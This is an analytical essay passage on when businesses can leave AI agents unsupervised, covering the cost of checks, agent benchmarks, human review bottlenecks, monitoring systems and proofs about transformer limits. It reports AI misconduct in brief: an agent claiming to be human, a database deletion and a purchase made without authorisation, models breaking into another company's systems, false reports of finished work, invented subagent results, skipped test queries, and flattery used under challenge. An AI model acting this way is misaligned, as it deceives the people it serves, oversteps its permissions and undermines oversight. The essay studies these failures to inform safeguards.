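Approval and review can both stop a bad order before it does any harm, but review only works if the agent's actions don't take effect until the review is done. If the agent cancels a supplier's contract halfway through the job, reading the final list won't undo the cancellation. Spot checks come too late to stop the errors they find, but they show the firm how often the agent fails.

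At least one company, StrongDM, has chosen not to have people review its agents' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a preprint from November, quotes the company's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper also describes an opposing camp, which believes that people must stay accountable and take part in review at every step. The right degree of supervision depends on the job, so a firm doesn't need one policy for everything.

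### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an order is bad, L the loss from a bad order, d the share of bad orders that a checker catches, and c the cost of one check. Without checks, the firm loses pL per order on average. With them, it pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on the failures the checker misses. Checking is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

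p × d × L > c

Suppose a bad order costs a firm $2,000, and an employee who spends an hour checking each order, at $40 an hour, catches 80% of the bad ones. Checking breaks even when the agent gets 40 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 2.5%, of orders wrong. If the agent gets 5% wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $80, which is more than its $40 cost. The firm would do better to stop checking if the error rate were 1%, because each check would then prevent only $16 in losses.

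The failure rate at which an agent can be left unsupervised differs from job to job. If a wrong refund costs $50 and a check costs $5, checking refunds isn't worth the money when the agent fails less than 12.5% of the time. An agent that fails 5% of the time could therefore handle refunds without supervision, but not orders.

If the agent's confidence helps predict its mistakes, the firm can also check only the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, the agent got 20 of 100 refunds wrong, and 16 of those mistakes were among the 25 refunds it was least sure of. Checking all 100 would cost $500 and save $800, a net benefit of $300. Checking only the doubtful 25 would cost $125 and save $640, a net benefit of $515. The agent gets only about 5% of the other 75 wrong, so checking them would lose money.

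This formula leaves out some costs. A checker may reject good work, and correcting a bad order takes time even when she catches it. The firm also has to estimate p, which takes many checks. If the true failure rate were at the 2.5% threshold, a checker who catches 80% of failures would still find nothing wrong in 150 orders about 5% of the time. So about 150 checks that find no failures, at a cost of $6,000, would be reasonable evidence that the rate is below the threshold.

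### Rare and very large losses

The rule can be wrong when a few failures are far more expensive than the rest. Suppose the agent gets 1% of orders wrong, at the usual cost of $2,000 each, but one order in 10,000 leads to a $5 million disaster, such as the loss of the firm's whole customer database. Averaged over all orders, ordinary failures cost $20 per order and disasters cost $500. If a checker catches 80% of both, each check saves an average of $416, more than ten times its price.

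But the firm probably wouldn't know this, because it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 supervised orders. In that case, even honest records would show a 1% failure rate and a typical loss of $2,000. The formula would then give a saving of $16 per check, and the firm would stop checking.

Testing for longer is impractical. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 orders, the firm would need about 30,000 orders without a disaster, which would take around three years at 40 orders a day. Other industries set much stricter targets, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite.

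Average loss is also the wrong measure when a single loss would end the business. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 million on an order averages $500 per order, but the wholesaler would go out of business before it could recover the $5 million over the next 10,000 orders.

Limiting the largest possible loss is usually easier than estimating how often it will happen. The firm could cap the value of an order, let the agent read the customer database but not change it, keep backups the agent can't reach, and require approval for irreversible actions. The rule then works reasonably well for the remaining decisions.

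### An agent that ran a shop

Tests of whole jobs show how far current agents are from these thresholds. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

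Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve strategies. According to The Decoder, an online publication about AI, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable. The Decoder also calls the manager's results mixed and reports that the phase exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

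Anthropic changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the better model helped and how much the manager did. Profit is also a weak test of reliability, since a shop can make money while getting many decisions wrong. Project Vend was a sensible place to leave an agent largely alone because the stakes were low. Customers tried harder than most to exploit the agent, but the worst they were likely to do was get tungsten too cheaply.

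### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's at least as good.

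The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase comes from better harnesses. The newer agents had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

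This is rapid progress, but an agent that fails 84% of the time needs its results reviewed. If a failed project costs the client $200 and a reviewer catches 80% of failures, a review is worth paying for if it costs less than about $135.

Having another AI review the work might save a client money, but it can let substandard work through. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files in real applications, and calibrated it to match human judges on earlier models. On Opus 4.8, a newer model, it accepted 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 8.3%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, more than half of the projects it accepted were below professional standard. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose an agent but not decide whether to pay for a particular job.

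A client can't simply leave the short projects unsupervised either. Time horizons work fairly well for programming, but success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. Current agents can finish in minutes some work that takes people hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

The projects also leave out much of what an employee does. Scale Labs excluded work that needed direct contact with the client, and Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. However, the standard is demanding, since a client might accept a slightly worse animation that costs a tenth as much.

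### Research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work with no fixed answer. The team includes several of the Princeton researchers who studied reliability. The tests used the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from those a model was trained on.

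For each of the two questions, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to GPUs and the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on their rented machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

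The agents showed poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Review tools rejected most drafts, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. Both stopped before spending half of their $3,000. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, except that this agent ran out of money in just over two days.

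A person approving each action would probably have missed the problem, because the individual experiments mostly ran correctly. Reviewing the result exposed the problem, but only after six days. A researcher who checked in after five hours might have told the agent to keep exploring. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, but the case suggests that a person should review the few decisions that set the direction of open-ended work.

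Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

### The laboratories' own figures

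AI companies use agents for research more than almost anyone else, but they report a lot of human involvement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI measured this itself, using an AI classifier and counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

The figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share that agents complete unaided is lower than it may seem. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. But the figure doesn't distinguish between interventions, which could range from a brief clarification to a rescue.

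Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale. At the top level, AI works with no human involvement, and Anthropic said it had not reached that level in any area it measured.

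Anthropic also produced the 26% figure itself, from work records such as Slack messages. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measurements. Until then, the figure is best read as the company's own estimate of how much work its staff delegate. It doesn't measure how often the results were right.

Anthropic runs too many agents for its staff to approve every action. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Another program therefore supervises most individual actions. Its value depends on how many failures it catches, which can't be inferred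 from the share of actions it blocks.

### Human review as the bottleneck

The effort needed to check work matters more as agents produce more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before they take effect. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

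The company reached its target after ten months. By April 2026, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total also tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after.

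A reviewer who approves an agent's work without comment may have read it carefully or barely looked at it. In the ordering example, suppose a hurried employee catches only 20% of bad orders instead of 80%. Checking would then cost more than it saves whenever the agent's failure rate is below 10%, four times the earlier threshold. An agent that fails 5% of the time would seem ready to work alone, even though it had become no more reliable. Those checks would waste money, but the firm should improve them before it abandons them.

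The extra code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This could mean that AI review successfully replaced human review, or that human review hadn't been catching much. The researchers warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

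Two preprints from October 2026 suggest that review is getting harder to sustain elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes written with AI, although that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. But among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

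*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The paper's own study, at the researchers' company, found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

### Mistakes, unauthorised actions and false reports

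A single failure rate also hides differences in what went wrong, and the right precaution depends on the cause.

The simplest way an unsupervised agent can fail is by making a mistake. In 2025, an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business relies on. Rabanser and colleagues note that its instructions forbade this, so a written rule may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. A more capable agent should make fewer of them, and backups and restricted access can limit the damage from those that remain.

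An agent can also do its task competently but take actions that nobody authorised. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. In a more serious case, OpenAI found in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in response. In September, OpenAI said that some of the work had resumed under stronger controls and some remained paused.

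Better performance on the task doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse by increasing what the agent can do. The problem also makes the firm's estimate of L less reliable. The wholesaler might expect a bad order to cost at most $2,000, but that limit on its losses holds only if the agent does nothing except place orders.

An agent makes a false report when it presents work as something it isn't. One client on the Remote Labor Index wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. Someone who looked only at the picture might well have accepted the work.

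False reports make checks less effective because the checker relies partly on what the agent provides. The checker can address this by inspecting the work itself, such as a 3D model or a supplier's confirmation of an order. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

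### Testing an agent that keeps learning

An agent that learns on the job is harder to leave unsupervised, because its behavior may change after the firm has tested it. Suppose the wholesaler completes its 150 clean checks and stops approving orders. The agent then adds a note that one supplier gives a discount on large orders, and the next day it starts buying far more stock than the firm can sell. The checks were sound, but they couldn't have caught this problem because the agent hadn't yet written the note.

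Learning can raise average performance and still introduce a new risk. In the Apple study described earlier, agents that learned from old transcripts completed more database tasks but also skipped test queries. A firm that tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the skipped queries.

The firm has to retest even an agent that has stopped learning. Suppliers change their prices and customers change their habits, so an agent that passed in January may fail in July. Learning mainly affects how often the firm has to retest.

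Retesting after every update, as Pan and colleagues recommend, would take nearly four working days for 150 checks at 40 orders a day. An agent that updates its notes or weights every night would change several times before the firm finished testing the first version. With one update a month, the firm could check every order for the first four days after each update and leave the agent mostly alone for the rest of the month.

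Some of the testing can take less of an employee's time. The firm could keep a set of past orders with known correct answers and run each new version on them, as long as the agent can't save those answers in its notes. It could also run the old and new versions side by side on current orders and have an employee check only the orders where they differ. If they agree on 95% of 200 orders, she has ten to check. The comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, but it would show what the update had changed.

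Reversible updates limit the damage when a test misses something. If the firm saves a copy of the notes or the adapter before each change, it can restore the previous version within minutes, though it can't recover money already spent on unwanted stock. Notes are easier to correct than an adapter because someone can delete the line about the discount and keep everything else the agent has learned.

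The firm should also set spending limits and permissions in the harness, where the agent can't change them. The harness enforces them whatever the agent's notes or weights contain. The agent can then learn which supplier is cheapest, but nothing it learns will let it approve a $50,000 order that exceeds its limit.

The two goals also conflict because supervision provides much of what an agent learns from. When employees check its orders, they produce the kind of corrections that Tablan's agents learned from. If nobody checks the work, the agent has to learn from whatever consequences it can observe, such as a rejected order.

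Continued spot checks provide some corrections, but they are slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%. If an employee checks one order in 20, or two a day, and catches 80% of the bad ones she sees, she will take about six working days on average to find the first. By then the agent has placed around 250 orders, 25 of them bad, at a cost of $50,000. If she instead reviews every order before approving it after an update, she will usually catch the first bad one on the first morning.

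## Whether the transformer architecture rules it out

Tests, spending limits and spot checks are sensible for any agent. But if the transformer architecture prevented agents from learning a job or doing it reliably, the wholesaler would always have to supervise its agents closely. Several researchers believe it does, or that the usual way of training transformers does. Some of their arguments are mathematical proofs, so the main question about those is whether they apply to an agent doing office work.

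### A fixed amount of computation per token

A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on a model with three billion weights. Every prompt of 17 tokens took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation. They build an argument on this with three premises:

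1. Given N tokens, a model does roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. Nobody can correctly complete a task in fewer steps than it needs.

They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains such a task. (Hallucinating usually means producing a plausible falsehood, but they also count answers that are right by luck.) They add that agents can't do such tasks either, or check each other's work on them. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, as saying of agents that "there is no way they can be reliable", and notes that the paper has had no peer review. Sikka now works at Vianai Systems, whose products the paper cites among the possible remedies.

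The examples don't support so broad a conclusion. One example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, one for each number. By the first premise, the model does at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is always more than n³.

Another example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Checking it against every alternative would take about 10¹⁷ comparisons, which would be slow on any computer. However, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, and an agent can write and run a program that does this.

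Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. To check a claim that AB = C for n × n matrices, an agent can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each check takes about 3n² multiplications, instead of the n³ needed to compute the product by the standard method. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 checks with new random lists leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

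Sikka and Sikka accept that several models can do more than a single model, and that combining a model with other software may overcome the limits. The second point applies to most agents in use, including the wholesaler's, because they have tools.

### What written reasoning adds

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves a more precise limit. Suppose a warehouse has five shelves with one crate on each. An agent reads a list of swaps, such as "shelves 1 and 4, then shelves 2 and 4", and has to work out which crate ends up on shelf 1. A person would follow the swaps in order, because the effect of each one depends on those before it. A transformer processes all the prompt's tokens at once, layer by layer. If it has 50 layers and answers immediately, it can do only about 50 steps in sequence, however long the list is.

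Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer working this way can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, even as the input grows. The proof assumes the model stores its numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than real models use. Most computer scientists believe that following a list of swaps of any length lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

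The limit may not matter for lists of realistic length. A model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, and 20 would cover about a million. A model with dozens of layers might have enough depth for any list a warehouse would produce, if training happened to find this method.

Written reasoning offers a simpler way out. After each swap, the model writes down the new order of the crates, so the next line depends only on the line before it and one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps:

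| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, at best |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five crates |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row includes matrix multiplication and probably almost everything a wholesaler needs to calculate. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a transformer with few layers can solve problems that would otherwise need many layers if it writes out its steps.

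These results concern a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. Similarly, Sikka and Sikka object to reasoning models partly because many complex tasks need far more steps than a model's token budget allows. Each step can also go wrong, so LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies to long written calculations.

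A short program avoids both problems because a computer can follow a million swaps almost instantly and without a mistake. The agent only has to write the program correctly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of how writing out steps can help. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled out the word and reliably counted one D. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of eight letters.

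The computational limit applies to what a model can do in one step. An agent that answers immediately, without working through the problem or using a tool, may fail at a long chain of dependent steps however much it knows. This is a good reason to design the harness carefully, but it doesn't show that an agent can't do the job.

### Some errors or too many

Other proofs concern false statements. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and the correct ones, where a computer could in principle calculate the correct answers. It proves that no model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so every model gets some answers wrong.

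A diagonal argument lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines a function whose correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, whose correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the result holds for any architecture, training method or data. It therefore can't show that transformers are less reliable than other programs. The wholesaler relies on accounting software that can't compute every function either.

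The proof also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. It would hold even if only one answer in a trillion were wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction and advises caution about drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that may keep making errors forever, with a limit only on how often. A higher limit makes it possible to generate more collections of languages. For some collections, though, an adversary can stop any program from ever producing a correct string. The languages are abstract sets of strings, so the wholesaler can't use these results to predict how many refunds its agent will get wrong.

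Kalai and colleagues come closer to a practical estimate. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are random falsehoods of the same form. Any language model can take the test by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − r − δ

Here r is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is about 0.5%, because there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The other correction, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and pretraining normally makes it small. If δ is close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will produce false ones at least 19% of the time.

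Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model has to have seen it in training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof covers any model that closely fits the distribution of its training data, whether or not it uses attention or predicts one token at a time, so the transformer isn't the cause.

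It also covers only base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use, but it shows that the error isn't inevitable. An agent can similarly look up a supplier's address instead of relying on its weights.

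The definition of hallucination also matters. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution of source documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, and an agent that writes new sales reports would hallucinate routinely.

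*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) disagrees and blames the transformer. It argues that the architecture produces coherent language by relating words to other words, without any grounding in the world. This is a fair description of a model answering from its weights alone. But when the wholesaler's agent queries the database, the result depends on what customers have ordered. This gives the agent some grounding in the world, although it can still misread the result.

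### Why models guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches models to guess instead because of how developers grade them. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores about 76 if it guesses and 70 if it admits that it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who compete on those scores have a reason to train models that guess.

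They propose including a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, each wrong answer costs nine points. The model that guesses now scores 76 − (24 × 9), or −140, while the one that abstains still scores 70. The rewards for Cursor Tab described earlier follow the same rule with t at 0.25.

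Abstaining reduces the harm caused by an agent's ignorance, though it doesn't make the agent more knowledgeable. The wholesaler's agent could pass doubtful refunds to an employee, but in the Princeton tests, models' confidence was often a poor guide to which cases were doubtful. An agent that handed over half its cases would also save the firm much less work.

An employee should check the order itself instead of asking the agent whether it is sure. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group challenged what they believed were a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other methods of persuasion.

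### Learning from text and learning from experience

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed object to how developers train language models. In an October 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that these models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also objected to the term "continual learning" because, in his view, "all learning is continual". People act and learn all the time, rather than learning in a separate phase that ends before the work begins.

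Sutton and Javed argue that a mind needs goals and has to learn from the results of its own actions, while language models learn mainly from what people have written. They also argue that if their big world hypothesis is right, whatever a model learns in advance will need constant correction. They want to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

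This describes pretraining better than later training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts, and in the Apple study such training improved agents on tasks they hadn't tried. But the developer still chooses the goals, and the learning normally stops at release. Sutton and Javed's criticism is strongest on that last point.

Their view of synthetic data seems too sweeping. Yang and colleagues' model learned far more from synthetic text than from the original documents. But the experiment doesn't show that synthetic data can replace experience doing a job.

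None of this is an argument against transformers in particular. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units. If he is right, the same ideas might help a transformer keep learning, but nobody has shown this for a large language model. His figure of a quarter is also a judgment, not a measurement. He and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, which nobody has built.

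### Whether a frozen model can imitate a learner

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds. The program improves because practice changes its weights, but the transformer's weights are frozen once its training ends. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all the program's weight changes using only what is in its context. Byrnes considers this impossible, and he thinks models trained to imitate human writing face the same problem.

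Byrnes illustrates it with a thought experiment. A developer removes everything about linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly. To understand eigenvectors, for example, it would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. The model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas, and it starts again from the same weights for every token. A student, by contrast, would change as she studied, so by the fourth week she might understand a page that made no sense to her in the first.

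One commenter suggested that a model could write as it goes. It could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text. The KV cache for that explanation would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text like the textbook. If a model can't make sense of a textbook in one pass through its layers, he doesn't think any set of notes will help.

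Another commenter pointed out a limitation of the KV cache. Early layers can read only what early layers stored for previous tokens, which has had little processing. Later layers' results can reach the early layers only through the tokens the model writes. The first commenter agreed but thought this might be enough, especially if reinforcement learning rewarded useful explanations. They admitted that current models are bad at this.

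Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle simulate any computer by writing out each step, which fits Merrill and Sabharwal's result. His claim is therefore a prediction that training won't produce a model that can build up new ideas this way, rather than a theorem about transformers.

The comments also show that an experiment on this question can easily mislead. One reader cited a transformer that had trained on records of another agent learning a task and then seemed to learn faster than that agent. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend work out how to beat a video game can beat it quickly afterwards, but hasn't learned how to learn. In a better test, the records would stop before the first agent reached its best performance, and the transformer would have to keep improving beyond anything it had seen. The reader conceded that the experiment's graph didn't show such improvement.

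Frozen models can clearly learn something new in context. They improved with experience on Continual Learning Bench, and agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games as they play. But these tasks involve at most a few new rules, while linear algebra consists of many new ideas that depend on each other. Byrnes says nobody has run his experiment, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

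Most of the wholesaler's work wouldn't require learning of that kind anyway. A new refund policy combines ideas the model already has, such as deadlines and receipts. Byrnes's argument would matter much more for an agent expected to develop a new branch of mathematics.

The argument also leaves out systems that train their weights on the job. If software collects data and updates a model in a loop, Byrnes attributes the learning to that software, not to imitation. He also doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help, but he presents this as a belief separate from the argument.

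### Missing parts and the harness

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, suggest that the trouble lies in how the parts of a learning system fit together. Their paper describes three systems, based on how people and animals learn:

- **System A** learns by observation, as a baby learns the sounds of a language by listening.
- **System B** learns by action, as a toddler learns to walk by trying.
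- **System M** controls the other two. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, and decides when to explore, practise or replay a memory.

Developers train language models with a long phase of System A (pretraining), then a separate phase of System B (reinforcement learning). People do the work of System M by choosing the data and deciding when each phase starts. Dupoux and colleagues say the model learns "essentially nothing" after release. They argue that a larger training set can't fix this, because the real world always produces new cases and keeps changing.

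This design doesn't rule out a transformer as System A or B, so the practical question is whether a harness could serve as System M. For each of the three abilities that Dupoux and colleagues consider missing, the table shows what current agents have.

| Missing ability | Closest thing in current agents | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to learn from | Notes written by the model and scheduled reviews of past sessions | Control over the data that trains their weights |
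| Switching between ways of learning | A harness that can send the agent to a document, a test query or a person | Flexible rules, since engineers usually write them in advance |
| Sensing their own performance | Failed tests, corrections and stated confidence | Confidence that reliably identifies mistakes |

The wholesaler could build a crude version. If employees corrected more than three of the agent's last 20 refunds, the harness could stop the agent from approving refunds, have it reread the policy, and save the corrected cases for the next round of training. Fallah and colleagues' system, which trained an agent while it worked, could supply the weight updates.

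Dupoux and colleagues might object that such rules are as rigid as the methods they criticise, although their own System M would also stay fixed during an agent's life. They propose that its rules come instead from an outer process, modelled on evolution, that would try out many versions of the whole system and keep what worked. Each simulated lifetime would provide only one data point, so the process might need millions of lifetimes.

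An agent's sense of its own performance is probably the hardest of the three abilities for a harness to supply. A program can count corrections, but that count misses mistakes nobody has noticed. The agent also has to judge when stored experience is relevant. According to *When Memories Get Good*, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a note where it doesn't belong, while Claude ignores the same note. This difference between two models in the same role suggests that better training may solve some of the problem without a new architecture.

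Dupoux and colleagues admit System M is only a blueprint. They describe recent methods for adapting models during use as "minor variations" on a rigid system. They think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of situations is "probably decades away", but give no calculation for that estimate. They also compare AI with children, who learn a whole language from experience. An agent could be much worse at learning than a child and still learn to handle a wholesaler's refunds.

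### When a transformer becomes something else

The proofs cover less than people sometimes claim. Merrill and Sabharwal's TC⁰ limit applies to transformers that answer without writing anything first. Xu and colleagues' result applies to every computer program, and Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to pretrained models of any design. None gives an error rate for an agent that reasons in writing, looks things up and can decline to answer. The broader claims about learning are conjectures, and most concern frozen weights or training on human text.

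It is also unclear how much a developer can change a transformer before it stops being the current architecture. Giving a model notes and tools does not change its network. A LoRA adapter adds to the network's existing matrices, and test-time training changes some of the weights as the model reads. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites work on looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, and on transformers whose number of layers grows with the input. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested letting the first layer read the last layer's results for the previous token. Most researchers would probably still call all of these transformers.

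A more useful test is whether a change removes the property an argument depends on. The TC⁰ result depends on the model taking a fixed number of sequential steps before it answers. The commenter's proposal would remove that limit, but an adapter wouldn't. Byrnes's argument depends on frozen weights, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary transformer whose adapter is retrained every night. Anyone who predicts that transformers will never learn a job should therefore say whether they include transformers that keep training.

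Adding sequential steps slows training. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all the tokens of a passage at once. If the first layer had to wait for the last layer to finish with the previous token, much of that advantage would disappear. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any model trained at such a scale, transformer or not, will probably have similar limits for this reason. Whether developers could accept some loss of speed depends on their hardware and on how much training the new design would need.

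## Whether hardware and training limits rule it out

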